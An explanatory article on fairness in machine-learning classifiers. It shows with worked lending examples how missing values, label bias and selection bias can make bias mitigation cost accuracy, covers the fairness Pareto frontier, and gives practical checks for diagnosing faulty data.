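# Bias mitigation under missing values and label noise: why reducing disparity can cost accuracy

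## What group fairness, missing values and label noise mean

Group fairness is the branch of machine learning that compares how a model treats different groups of people, such as men and women or Black and White patients. Most research in it covers classifiers, models that put each person into one of two classes, such as likely or not likely to repay a loan. A disparity, or gap, is a difference between groups in a classifier's decisions or error rates. A fairness intervention, or mitigation method, is any change to the data, training or outputs meant to reduce that gap.

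When a model makes more mistakes about one group than another, bias mitigation often closes the gap but lowers overall accuracy. The fairness rule itself may cause this drop. The drop may also come from the data, if outcomes were recorded wrongly or one group's records have missing values. The intervention then reduces the gap without fixing the data problems behind it. The practical question is when the data are at fault and what to do instead.

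### Accuracy, error rates and gaps

A classifier learns from past cases. Each case has features (income, payment history), a group, and a label, the outcome the model should predict. Suppose a lender once lent to every applicant, so it has a repayment record for each one. Repaying is the positive label, and approving a loan is a positive prediction. The counts below compare a new model's decisions with those records for 100 applicants in each group.

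| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Repaid, model approves | 54 | 28 |
| Repaid, model rejects | 6 | 12 |
| Defaulted, model approves | 8 | 6 |
| Defaulted, model rejects | 32 | 54 |

Accuracy is the share of predictions that match the labels. It is 86% in group A, 82% in group B and 84% overall. The base rate is the share of a group whose label is positive, which is 60% in group A and 40% in group B. The true positive rate is the share of repayers the model approves, which is 54 of 60 (90%) in group A and 28 of 40 (70%) in group B. The false positive rate is the share of defaulters it approves, which is 20% in group A and 10% in group B.

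Demographic parity, or statistical parity, requires the same rate of positive predictions in every group. If Ŷ is the prediction and G is the group, this means P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B). The lender's model approves 62% of group A and 34% of group B, so it misses parity by 28 percentage points. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, repeat two older objections to this criterion. First, a lender could satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the approval rates matched. Second, a perfect model fails it when base rates differ. Here a perfect model would approve 60 people in group A and 40 in group B, and making those numbers equal would require at least 20 mistakes among the 200 applicants.

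Their own proposal, equalized odds, compares people who have the same label. It requires P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B, Y = y) for both values of the label Y, which means equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. Equal opportunity is weaker and requires only equal true positive rates, so people who would repay should have the same chance of a loan, whatever their group. The lender's model violates equal opportunity because its true positive rates for the two groups differ by 20 percentage points.

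A perfect model always satisfies both of these criteria, which Hardt and colleagues count as a main advantage over demographic parity. This advantage requires correct labels, because if the labels are wrong for one group, a model that reproduces every error also satisfies the criteria. The criteria depend only on the counts of predictions, labels and groups, and Hardt and colleagues proved that quite different causal structures can produce identical counts. A table like the one above is therefore not enough to determine whether the model or the data caused the gap.

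### Three places to intervene

Hundreds of bias mitigation methods have been published, according to *BiMi Sheets* (Defrance, Bied and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a standard form for documenting them. The methods are usually classified by whether they act on the training data (pre-processing), the training itself (in-processing) or the finished model's outputs (post-processing).

The simplest change to the data is to remove the group attribute. This often fails because other features, such as a postcode, reveal the group. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, call the disparity that remains the redlining effect, and their version also removes the features that correlate most strongly with the group.

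An example with ten job applicants illustrates two further methods. The employer hired four of the five men and two of the five women. Reweighing keeps every label but changes how much each case counts in training. Each case's weight is the frequency its combination of group and label would have if the two were unrelated, divided by the combination's actual frequency. Half the applicants are women and 60% of all applicants were hired, so if sex and hiring were unrelated, hired women would make up 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the data. They make up 20%, so each gets a weight of 30/20 = 1.5. Rejected men get a weight of 2, hired men 0.75 and rejected women 0.67. With these weights, the hiring rate is 60% for both sexes.

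Massaging changes the labels themselves. A preliminary model scores everyone, and the method then relabels the cases nearest the decision boundary. The rejected woman with the highest score is relabeled as hired, and the hired man with the lowest score is relabeled as rejected. In this example, one such swap gives each sex three hires out of five. Whether the swap corrects errors or introduces them depends on whether the two original labels were wrong.

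The reductions method, from Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, builds the fairness rule into training. It writes the rule as a set of inequalities, for example that group B's approval rate may differ from the overall rate by at most two points, and attaches a price λ to each one. Training then searches for the model with the lowest value of

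error + Σ λₖ × (violation of inequality k).

In each round, an ordinary learning algorithm trains a model on cases that carry one penalty for predicting yes and another for predicting no. These penalties depend on the current weights of the inequalities that make up the fairness constraint. The method then raises the weights of the inequalities that the new model still violates. The final classifier picks one of the models from all the rounds at random for each decision. Its error on the training data is as low as the constraint allows, within a tolerance that the user sets.

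Equalized-odds post-processing, which Hardt and colleagues introduced along with the criterion, keeps the trained model but randomly changes some of its decisions, with probabilities that depend on the group. A small linear program finds the probabilities that equalise both error rates with the smallest loss of accuracy. For the invented lender, this means withdrawing one in five of group A's approvals and approving one in fifteen of group B's rejections. Both groups then have a true positive rate of 72% and a false positive rate of 16%, and overall accuracy drops from 84% to 78%. The gap closes almost entirely because repayers in group A lose loans, about eleven on average, while repayers in group B gain less than one.

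A lender that has the model's scores, and not just its yes-or-no decisions, can usually do better by setting a separate threshold for each group, since the decisions that change are then those for borderline applicants. Reject option classification is similar. *No evaluation without fair representation* (Legast, Calders and Fouss, 2025) describes it as a method that changes only low-confidence decisions, from negative to positive for the disadvantaged group and from positive to negative for the advantaged one. The user chooses which gap to reduce, such as the gap in demographic parity or in equal opportunity.

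These methods also differ in when they need to know each person's group. Equalized-odds post-processing needs this information at the moment of decision, when Agarwal and colleagues point out it may not be available. Their own method uses it only in training, as do reweighing and massaging. Agarwal and colleagues add that post-processing may miss the most accurate model that satisfies the rule. Hardt and colleagues had proved that it finds that model when the original score is the best possible one, but few real scores are.

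### Missing values

A missing value is an entry absent from a record whose other entries are intact, as when a patient has no cholesterol reading or an applicant leaves the income box blank. The reason the value is absent matters most. Statisticians call this reason the missingness mechanism and use a three-way classification that Donald Rubin introduced in 1976. Van Buuren illustrates the classification with a weighing scale in *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*.

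Values are missing completely at random (MCAR) when each had the same chance of being lost, as when a scale's batteries run out and some weights go unrecorded. Values are missing at random (MAR), a confusing name, when other recorded values account for the absences. For example, the scale may fail more often on a soft surface than on a hard one, but somebody noted the surface each time, and within each type of surface the failures are pure chance. Values are missing not at random (MNAR) when their absence depends on something unrecorded. If the scale fails more often under heavy objects, the absence depends on the weight itself. The missing weights are then mostly large, but the records don't show this.

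Data about people rarely fit the flat-battery case. *Adapting Fairness Interventions to Missing Values* (Feng, Calmon and Wang, 2023) gives the example of low-income patients, who more often lack the results of costly medical tests. These results are MAR if the records include income and income fully explains who went untested. If the records omit income, the results are probably MNAR. Answers to survey questions about drinking are more clearly MNAR, because the stigma of alcoholism leads people who have it to skip the questions. Some blanks have no underlying value, so estimating one would make no sense. For example, a respondent who has not been ill should skip a question about how quickly they were treated.

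Many learning algorithms cannot handle missing values, so the standard practice is imputation, which means filling each blank with an estimate such as the average or the most common value. Feng and colleagues call imputing first and training afterwards impute-then-classify. In the drinking example, once a blank is filled with the average answer, the model cannot distinguish people who gave that answer from people who refused to answer, even though the refusal was itself informative. A missingness indicator, an extra feature that equals 1 where the original value was missing and 0 elsewhere, preserves that information.

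Missing values lead to a disparity when one group is missing more values than another, or more informative ones. The model then has less information about that group and makes more errors on it, even if the training procedure treats all records alike. Missing values can also lower the accuracy ceiling, which is the highest accuracy any model can reach on the data under a given fairness constraint.

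### Wrong labels and absent records

Labels can be wrong even when no values are missing. The observed label is the outcome recorded in the data, and the true label is the outcome the model should predict. Label noise is any mismatch between the two. If a clerk mistypes one outcome in fifty, regardless of whose it is, the noise is spread evenly across groups. Label noise is called label bias when the rate or direction of the errors differs between groups.

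Label bias can distort the measured gap between groups as well as the model. Suppose the six people in group B whom the lender's model approved but the records list as defaulters had in fact repaid. The model's accuracy in group B would then be 88% instead of 82%, which is higher than its accuracy in group A. The gap in true positive rates would shrink from 20 points to 16, even though the model is the same.

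Selection bias is a different fault, in which whole records are absent from the data in a way that depends on group, label or both. The labels on the remaining records may all be correct. *How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) gives the Dutch childcare benefits scandal as a possible case. The tax administration used a model to pick benefit recipients for fraud audits, and its training data relied heavily on tips from citizens. If people were quicker to report foreigners than Dutch nationals, fraud by Dutch nationals would be under-represented in the data, and foreigners would look riskier than they were.

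Favier and colleagues also model label bias and selection bias mathematically, assuming that the distortion depends only on a person's group and true label. Label bias then changes probabilities linearly. If a fifth of group B's positive labels turn negative and no negative labels turn positive, an applicant with a true 50% chance of repaying appears in the data to have a 40% chance. Selection bias multiplies the odds by a constant. If half of group B's positive records never enter the data, even odds become one to two, and the same applicant appears to have a 33% chance. The assumption is strong, since real recording errors often depend on other things too, but it makes clear that the two biases distort the data differently.

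A well-known example of label bias is a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to pick patients for programmes that give extra attention to people with complex needs. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, obtained its inputs, scores and objective for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital. The algorithm did not use race. Its label was the patient's total medical cost in the following year, which stood in for need because sicker people generally receive more care. The costs were recorded correctly, but at the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients generated on average $1,801 less per year than White patients, so the label understated how ill they were. The paper points to barriers that poorer patients face in reaching care, lower trust in the health system and doctors' perceptions of Black patients.

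The algorithm predicted cost well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients later cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059, so a check against the algorithm's own label would have given little cause for concern. The disparity appeared when Obermeyer and colleagues compared scores with health. At the score that triggered automatic identification for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. The researchers then simulated a correction that replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. This raised the Black share of those automatically identified from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained new models that differed only in their label. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was cost and 26.7%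 when it was the number of active chronic conditions.

Missing features reduce accuracy because the model has less information about some people, and equalising error rates can then mean discarding information about everyone else. Wrong labels reduce accuracy because the model learns the wrong pattern. If the test data contain the same errors, some correct predictions also count as mistakes, which is one reason researchers dispute whether fairness and accuracy conflict.

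## Telling a gap caused by the model from a gap caused by the data

A team that finds a gap between groups can work on the model or on the data, and it may spend months on the wrong one. To help with this choice, *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2023) divides a model's unfairness into two parts. Epistemic discrimination comes from choices made in developing the model, so a better model or a better fairness intervention would remove it. Aleatoric discrimination comes from the data and affects every model that relies on those data. The terms come from research on uncertainty, where epistemic uncertainty is ignorance of the best model and aleatoric uncertainty is chance in the outcomes.

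Wang and colleagues argue that if one group's records have many more missing features, collecting the missing data helps more than choosing a more complex model. If the model is of a type that cannot represent the pattern in one group, more data about that group will not close the gap. For example, a credit model that gives income the same weight for everyone will stay inaccurate for a group for which income matters less. The aleatoric limit on accuracy is fixed only for the data as they stand, and a lender can raise it by recording more about its applicants.

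### The fairness Pareto frontier

Researchers usually test a new intervention against older ones on the same few datasets. This shows which method is the best tried so far, but not whether an untried one could do much better. Separating the two kinds of discrimination requires knowing the best that any model could do.

Wang and colleagues call this limit the fairness Pareto frontier. In simplified notation it is

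frontier(α) = max P(Ŷ = Y) over all classifiers with disparity ≤ α,

where α is the largest gap the user will tolerate. The maximum covers every possible classifier, including ones that decide partly at random, and it assumes unlimited data and computing power. Each value of α gives one accuracy ceiling, and together the ceilings form a curve. The disparity can be the gap in positive predictions, in error rates or in accuracy, and the definition allows limits on several of these at once. When α is 1, the limit has no effect, and the ceiling is the accuracy of the Bayes optimal classifier, which always predicts the likelier label given the features.

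The curve never rises as the limit tightens, and it has no sudden dips, because a user can mix two classifiers. If one has 80% accuracy and a gap of 20 points, and another has 70% accuracy and no gap, a lender who flips a coin for each applicant to choose between them gets 75% accuracy and a gap of at most 10 points.

A model's distance below the frontier, at the same size of gap, measures its epistemic discrimination. *Uncertainty-based Fairness Measures* (2023) describes aleatoric discrimination as the distance between the frontier and 100% accuracy. That distance also includes errors unrelated to group membership, since few outcomes are fully predictable for anyone. Comparing the frontier before and after a fault enters the data is therefore more informative than its height alone.

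### A worked example

Suppose groups A and B are the same size, and half the people in each would repay a loan. The lender has one feature, a credit flag. When recorded, the flag is "yes" for 90% of repayers and "no" for 90% of defaulters in both groups. The flag is missing for a random half of group B, so whether it is missing is unrelated to repayment. The model may use each applicant's group.

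In group A, the best rule follows the flag and is right 90% of the time. In group B, that rule is also right 90% of the time when the flag is present, but when the flag is blank, no rule beats a coin toss. The best possible accuracy in group B is therefore 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70%. Without a fairness constraint, the highest possible overall accuracy is 80%. If the model tosses a coin for the blanks, its true positive rate is 90% in group A and 70% in group B, and its false positive rate is 10% in group A and 30% in group B.

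Exact equalized odds requires these rates to match. Because the base rate is 50% in both groups, their accuracies must then match as well. No rule can raise group B's accuracy above 70%, so group A's has to fall to 70%. The model can do this by ignoring the flag for a random half of group A and tossing a coin for them too. Overall accuracy falls from 80% to 70%, and group B gains nothing. Closing a gap by making the better-served group worse off is called levelling down.

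Allowing some gap between the groups reduces the accuracy loss. If each error rate may differ by up to 10 points, group A can have a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20%. Its accuracy is then 80%, and overall accuracy is 75%.

| Gap allowed in each error rate | Best accuracy in A | Best accuracy in B | Overall ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 5 points | 75% | 70% | 72.5% |
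| 10 points | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| 15 points | 85% | 70% | 77.5% |
| 20 points or more | 90% | 70% | 80% |

If the lender's actual model satisfies exact equalized odds with 66% accuracy, a better intervention could recover at most 4 points. Better data could raise accuracy further. If the lender obtained the flag for half of the applicants who lack it, the best achievable accuracy in group B would rise to 80%, and the ceiling under exact equalized odds would rise too, which would benefit both groups.

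The ceiling also depends on the fairness criterion. Demographic parity doesn't lower accuracy in this example, because the 80% model already approves half of each group. Equal opportunity doesn't lower it either, provided the model approves 90% of the group B applicants whose flag is blank. The true positive rate is then 90% in both groups and overall accuracy is still 80%, but the false positive rate is 50% in group B and 10% in group A. With the same missing values, enforcing one criterion therefore lowers accuracy by 10 points, while enforcing either of the other two doesn't lower it.

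The ceiling also depends on whether the model may use group membership. If it may not, it must treat all applicants with the same flag alike, and any use of the flag benefits group A more, because everyone in that group has one. The model can then equalise both error rates only by making predictions unrelated to the flag. The ceiling under exact equalized odds drops to 50% in both groups, a loss of 20 points for group B, which the rule is meant to protect. With a tolerance of 10 points, the ceiling is 70% in group A, 60% in group B and 65% overall. The definition from Wang and colleagues covers models with and without access to group membership, but the models in their experiments had access.

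### Estimating the frontier from data

The lender in the example can distinguish only five kinds of applicant: yes or no in group A, and yes, no or blank in group B. A linear program can find the ceiling exactly by treating the probability of approval for each kind as an unknown. Wang and colleagues point out that this works for any finite list of feature combinations, but that the list grows exponentially with the number of features. Continuous features have no finite list. The researchers therefore search over confusion matrices instead of classifiers.

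A confusion matrix records how often a classifier makes each prediction for people with each label. With two labels and two groups, the groups' matrices have eight entries in total: the true positive, false negative, false positive and true negative rates for each group. Overall accuracy is a sum of the four true positive and true negative rates, each weighted by the share of the population with that group and label. The fairness limits are also simple sums and differences of entries. Searching over all possible classifiers therefore becomes an optimization with eight unknowns, however many features the data have.

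Most such matrices do not correspond to any classifier. A perfect matrix, with no errors in either group, satisfies equalized odds, so an optimization with no further condition would always return it. When Wang and colleagues ran their method without the further condition, the ceiling was close to 100% at every tolerance. They note that earlier work by Kim, Chen and Talwalkar (2020) required only that the rates in each row add up to one, which leaves the ceiling too high.

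The missing condition comes from the statistician David Blackwell, who worked out in the early 1950s when one source of information is at least as useful as another for every possible decision. A classifier computes its prediction from the features, so the prediction can never be more useful than the features themselves. One can picture this as a betting game. A player chooses one of several bets on a randomly drawn person, and each bet pays an amount that depends on the person's group and label. A player who sees only the prediction cannot expect to win more than a player who sees all the features:

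Σ over ŷ of maxᵢ Σ aᵢ(g, y) P(G = g, Y = y, Ŷ = ŷ) ≤ E[ maxᵢ Σ aᵢ(g, y) P(G = g, Y = y | X) ].

Here aᵢ(g, y) is the payoff of bet i for a person in group g with label y, X stands for the features, and the inner sums run over all combinations of group and label. The left side is the expected win from seeing the prediction, which depends on the confusion matrix, and the right side is the expected win from seeing the features, which depends only on the data. Blackwell's result also holds in reverse, so if a matrix satisfies the inequality for every possible set of bets, some classifier produces that matrix.

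In the two-group example, one set of bets rules out the perfect matrix. The player guesses the label and wins 1 for a correct guess about someone in group B and nothing for anyone in group A. Half the population is in group B, and the features allow 70% accuracy there, so a player who sees the features expects to win 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. A player who sees a perfect prediction would win 0.5. This violates the inequality, so no classifier can produce that matrix. Adding the inequality to the optimization limits accuracy in group B to 70%, and exact equalized odds then limits group A to 70% as well. The estimated ceiling falls from 100% to the correct value of 70%.

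Real data require more than one inequality, and there are infinitely many to choose from. The algorithm therefore adds them one at a time. In each round it

1. finds the most accurate matrix that satisfies the fairness limits and all the inequalities collected so far;
2. searches for the bets whose inequality this matrix violates most;
3. stops if it finds no violation, and otherwise adds that inequality and starts again.

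The list of inequalities is incomplete at every stage, so the optimization may still allow some matrices that no classifier can produce. Its answer is therefore an upper bound on the true maximum accuracy. A real intervention produces an actual classifier, so its accuracy is attainable and gives a lower bound. The frontier lies between the two bounds. If they are close, the intervention is close to the best possible. If they are far apart, the intervention may be poor, or the upper bound may be loose.

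The accuracy of the upper bound also depends on how well a trained model can estimate, from a finite dataset, the probability of every group and label given the features, which the right side of each inequality uses. Wang and colleagues prove that their algorithm converges if it runs indefinitely with a fixed number of bets per inequality, but they have no guarantee for a limited number of rounds. They conjecture that the number of groups times the number of labels is enough bets, which would be four for the lender.

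### Simpler estimates from thresholds

*Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç and colleagues, 2026) gives an easier way to estimate the frontier for some fairness criteria. The method uses each person's group and soft label (the probability that the person's label is positive) but not the features. Without a fairness constraint, the best rule predicts the more likely label, so its probability of error for a person with soft label c is the smaller of c and 1 − c. In the two-group example, the soft labels are 0.9 or 0.1 where the flag is present and 0.5 where it is blank. The average error is 10% in group A and 30% in group B, which again gives 80% accuracy overall.

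A fairness constraint moves the threshold of one half by a different amount in each group. For demographic parity, the best rule approves people in the group with more approvals only if their soft label exceeds 1/2 + λ/(2π), where π is that group's share of the population. In the other group, the threshold is 1/2 − λ/(2π), where π is now the share of that group. A larger λ gives a smaller gap, so the method searches for the λ that brings the gap down to the tolerated size and then calculates the error from the soft labels. Sharma and colleagues prove how far off the estimates can be for a given sample size. In their experiments, the estimated minimum error was generally below the error of competing methods, even when the soft labels came from a simple model fitted to Adult, a set of US census records. The method handles only two groups and either demographic parity or equal opportunity, so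 it could not reproduce the equalized-odds column of the example.

Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, prove a more general result that replaces accuracy with any measure of the decision maker's benefit and allows many fairness measures, including ones that give priority to the worst-off group. The best rules are always group-specific thresholds on the predicted probability. The frontier depends on the population, the benefits and the fairness measure, and it is the same for pre-processing, in-processing and post-processing. Methods that look very different therefore tend towards the same decisions as they approach the frontier. In one of their examples, an in-processing method arrived at group-specific thresholds without access to group membership.

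They connect this to discrimination law, in which a court may ask whether the decision maker could have reached its goal with less inequality. At least in principle, it could have if its system is well below the frontier. If the system is on the frontier, no such alternative exists with the same features, although a claimant could still argue that the company should have collected better ones. Being on the frontier also doesn't make a rule acceptable. Wilms and Heitz show that, for some fairness measures, the best rule picks people with a lower chance of success over people with a higher one.

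### Experiments with complete and missing data

Wang and colleagues tested their method mainly on two datasets. In Adult, the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and the groups are women and men. In COMPAS, a set of criminal defendants' records published by the news organisation ProPublica, the task is to predict reoffending, and the groups are African-American and Caucasian defendants. They measured disparity as the largest difference between groups in any error rate.

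They first checked whether the upper and lower bounds meet by training a model close to the Bayes optimal one and applying two interventions to it, the reductions method and FairProjection, a post-processing method that adjusts predicted probabilities. On both datasets, the accuracy curves of the two interventions came close to the upper bound. They then compared five interventions starting from an ordinary random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, and the best still came close to the frontier. The same held for a German credit dataset and for a survey of US high school students with four racial groups and five bands of mathematics scores.

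Little epistemic discrimination therefore remained on complete data. Wang and colleagues conclude that new interventions designed only to raise accuracy at a given gap bring diminishing returns on datasets like these.

In the second part of the study, they erased each feature of each person with a probability of 10%, 50% or 70% in one group (women in Adult, African-American defendants in COMPAS) and always 10% in the other. They then filled every blank with the feature's most common value, estimated the frontier again and reran the reductions method.

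Both the frontier and the reductions method's curve fell as the erased share rose. Wang and colleagues plot the results as curves and do not tabulate the losses. Their explanation, which matches the worked example, is that outcomes in the damaged group become harder to predict and the fairness constraint passes that loss on to the other group. The intervention still reduced the gap, but it lowered overall accuracy by much more.

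### Limits of the experiments

Wang and colleagues estimated the frontier after filling in the blanks, which loses information, as in the drinking survey, so the fall in the frontier includes the effect of imputation as well as that of missing data. In the two-group example, suppose the lender replaces each blank with "yes", which is as common as "no". With a tolerance of 10 points, the overall ceiling drops from 75% to 72.5%, with 77.5% in group A and 67.5% in group B, although no more data have gone missing. Choosing an imputation method is part of developing the model, so this loss is epistemic by the paper's own definition, but Wang and colleagues count it as aleatoric. They used only one imputation method, so their experiment cannot show how much of the fall a better treatment of missing features would have prevented.

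The erasures were also random within each group, whereas in real data the fact that a value is missing is often informative. The results support the claim that unequal missingness lowers the ceiling, but they provide little evidence about how large the effect is in, for example, hospital data.

The finding that interventions come close to the frontier rests on a favourable setup. The models were trained on the whole dataset and tested on samples of it. Wang and colleagues chose this to remove estimation error from the comparison, but it also hides overfitting, in which a model learns chance patterns in its training data and does worse on new cases. A lender with 200 past applicants from group B could fall well below the frontier with the same intervention. Data on more applicants would then help, whereas if the frontier itself is low, the lender needs more complete or more informative records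 about each applicant. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) studies this problem, mainly for linear regression. Earlier theory had assumed full knowledge of the population, and the paper derives the losses from estimating the frontier with a finite sample and the best way to divide a sample between groups. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025) estimates the unfairness in the process that generates the data, separately from that of any one fitted model, and gives the uncertainty of those estimates.

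Wang and colleagues call Adult, COMPAS and the German credit data overused and say they chose them because most interventions have code for them. Their version of Adult had only six features (sex, age, working hours, education, marital status and relationship status), with age and working hours sorted into bands. The ceiling they found applies to those six features, and adding another, such as occupation, could raise it. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* also found that estimates of unfairness in the data change with the choice of features. A low frontier therefore does not prove that a group's outcomes are inherently hard to predict.

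*No-Free-Fairness* (2026) argues that some disparity is inherent in the task and that neither better data nor better algorithms can remove it in every case. It measures disparity by the ratio between the groups' error rates. In the worked example, the errors of 10% and 30% have a ratio of three. Errors of 1% and 3% have the same ratio but differ by only 2 points, so a limit on the difference could miss that gap. A team that sees a low frontier knows that a new intervention will not help much, but it still has to find out whether new data would.

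*Uncertainty-based Fairness Measures* raises two practical objections to the frontier: it requires a sophisticated optimization, and it detects discrimination only between whole groups. The threshold methods have since made the calculation easier for some criteria. The frontier is still restricted to groups, and Wang and colleagues list a version for individuals as future work.

More fundamentally, every estimate of the frontier treats the recorded data as the truth. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that comparisons between groups can be invalid under selection bias unless the analyst makes explicit assumptions about why records are missing. A frontier estimated from a sample with selection bias may differ from the population's frontier.

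Wrong labels are harder still, and Wang and colleagues did not test them. Their paper also classifies label errors inconsistently, naming measurement errors as a source of aleatoric discrimination but later listing noisy labels among the causes of epistemic discrimination. Both classifications can be right. If only the training labels are wrong, the model falls short of what correct labels would allow. If the labels that define accuracy are wrong as well, the frontier itself moves.

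In the two-group example, label noise can lead a lender to create a gap that did not exist. Suppose the credit flag is present for everyone, so the best model is correct for 90% of people in each group, but a randomly chosen fifth of group B's labels are flipped. Measured against the recorded labels, accuracy in group B is at most 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%. The frontier under exact equalized odds is then 74%, just as it would be if group B were harder to predict. A lender that enforces the constraint lowers accuracy in group A to 74%, while the model's true accuracy in group B stays at 90%, a real gap of 16 points.

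## Finding out which fault the data have

A fairness frontier estimated from faulty records can lead a lender to work on the wrong problem, so the team should examine the records first. Three of the four useful checks need only the data, their documentation and some population statistics. The fourth compares the records for a sample of people with the truth. It costs much more, but it is the only way to measure wrong labels directly.

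### Count the blanks by group and by label

The easiest check is to compare how often each feature is missing in each group. The US High School Longitudinal Study, which followed more than 23,000 students from 944 schools, shows how much the result can vary between features. Jeong, Wang and Calmon (2021), in *Fairness without Imputation*, compared White and Asian students with underrepresented minority students (Black, Hispanic, Native American and Pacific Islander students combined).

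| Feature | Missing, White and Asian students | Missing, underrepresented minority students |
|---|---|---|
| Student's mathematics identity | 4.8% | 7.8% |
| Student's confidence in mathematics | 14.0% | 20.1% |
| First caregiver's education | 22.8% | 29.8% |
| Second caregiver's education | 35.8% | 51.0% |

Feng and colleagues cite the same analysis but give 35.5% instead of 35.8%. The gap for the second caregiver is 15 points, but the gap between boys and girls is about one point. A team that checked only one feature, or only sex, could easily conclude that its data were fine.

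Jeong and colleagues link the large gap to the higher share of single-parent families among minority students. If a child has no second caregiver, the blank is accurate and there is no lost answer to recover. *Automated Data Cleaning can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-Based Decision Making* (Guha, Arif Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar case in US census data, where occupation is blank for people under 18 because the question does not apply to them. Counts of missing values do not distinguish these blanks from lost answers, so someone has to read the questionnaire to tell which they are.

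The next step is to split the counts by label. Suppose a lender finds that income is blank for 10% of both repayers and defaulters in group A, but for 20% of repayers and 40% of defaulters in group B. A blank is then unrelated to repayment in group A but associated with default in group B.

The split should be done within each group, because values can be missing completely at random in each group but not in the population as a whole, and vice versa, as Jeong and colleagues prove. If a random half of group B's incomes are missing and none of group A's, the losses are random within each group, but if group B is poorer, low incomes are missing more often in the combined data. Conversely, if high incomes tend to be missing in one group and low incomes in the other, the two patterns can cancel out in the combined data.

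The lender cannot tell from these counts whether applicants left the box blank because of the answer they would have given. To find out, it would have to contact some of them and ask.

In the datasets that fairness researchers use, values are often missing at different rates for different groups. Guha and colleagues examined five public datasets on income, credit and heart disease, four of which had missing values. In those four, they made six comparisons between groups defined by sex, race or age, and the disadvantaged group had more incomplete records in four of the comparisons. In an earlier conference version of the paper, they found 17 individual features that were missing at different rates, 14 of which were missing more often in the disadvantaged group.

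### Ask who produced each label, and how

Wrong labels leave no blanks to count, so the team has to find out what event created each label, who recorded it, and whether the same behaviour would have led to the same record in both groups. For the lender, this could mean asking whether branch staff are allowed to waive a late payment before the system records a default, and for which customers they do so.

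Courts use risk scores to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime, but developers train these scores on rearrests because nobody observes all crimes. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) reviews evidence on how far arrests differ from crimes committed. For violent crime, the limited evidence suggests that unequal policing is not a major factor in who gets arrested. For drug crime, surveys suggest that White people are at least as likely as Black people to use or sell drugs, yet Black people are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it. The label "rearrested" may therefore be fairly reliable for violent crime but badly biased for drug crime.

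This kind of inquiry can reveal a likely mechanism of bias and the bias's direction, but rarely its size. It can also show that the label measures the wrong thing even though every entry is correct, as when the hospital algorithm used medical costs as a proxy for illness.

### Compare the sample with the population

A team can detect selection bias, if at all, by comparing its records with an outside count of the people the model will serve. Suppose a lender's market has 100 people in group A, 60 of whom would repay, and 100 in group B, 40 of whom would repay. If half of group B's repayers never enter the data, the group's share of the records falls from 50% to 44%, and its apparent base rate falls from 40% to 25%. If the lender instead keeps those 20 people but records them as defaulters, group B's share stays at 50% and its apparent base rate falls to 20%. Comparing group shares therefore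 helps distinguish selection bias from label bias.

They are not proof, however. If 20 of group A's defaulters are also absent, each group has 80 records and the shares look right, although the base rates are now 75% and 25%. To detect this, the lender would need repayment rates for the whole population. These usually don't exist, because a bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

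### Why the observed labels cannot settle the matter

A lower observed base rate in one group may reflect a real difference or label bias, and the two can produce exactly the same data. In the following example, the lender has recorded a credit flag and an outcome for 100 people in group B.

| Group B | Flag "yes" | Flag "no" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded as repaid | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Recorded as defaulted | 22 | 38 | 60 |
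| Actually repaid, if the records are right | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Actually repaid, if a third of repayers are recorded as defaulters | 54 | 6 | 60 |

If the records are right, 62% of applicants with a "yes" would repay, but if a third of repayers are mislabelled, 93% would. A lender would want to treat these applicants very differently in the two cases, but it cannot work out which case it is in from the first two rows. More records would only confirm the same proportions. More features would not help in general either, because the observed labels could always be the true ones.

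Deciding between the two explanations requires information from outside the data, such as knowledge of how the label arose or a better measurement of the outcome.

### Re-check a small set of labels

The most direct way to find out is to draw a random sample of records and check each outcome against a better source, such as bank statements or a second medical examination. The sample should include both positive and negative labels from each group, and the reviewers should not see the original labels. If 10% of the 60 recorded defaulters in group B turn out to have repaid, and all the recorded repayers are correctly labelled, the group's true base rate of repayment is about 46%, not the recorded 40%.

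A small sample can detect only large differences. With 200 re-checked defaulters in each group, error rates of 5% and 10% differ by 5 points, with a margin of error of about 5 points. Re-checking four times as many would halve the margin. The sample can still be worth collecting, because it measures label bias without assuming anything about base rates.

Often there is no better source to check the data against. For example, no one can look up the crimes that never led to an arrest. According to Guha and colleagues, the common fairness datasets have no verified clean version, and nobody can check a record against the person it describes because the publishers removed the names.

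Automated error detection takes less effort but gives much weaker evidence. Guha and colleagues used cleanlab, a tool that looks for labels that conflict with a trained model's predictions. In most of their comparisons, it flagged a larger share of the privileged group's labels than of the disadvantaged group's. The evidence on outliers was mixed. They concluded that the rate of missing values tends to differ between groups, but that they had too little evidence to say the same of other errors.

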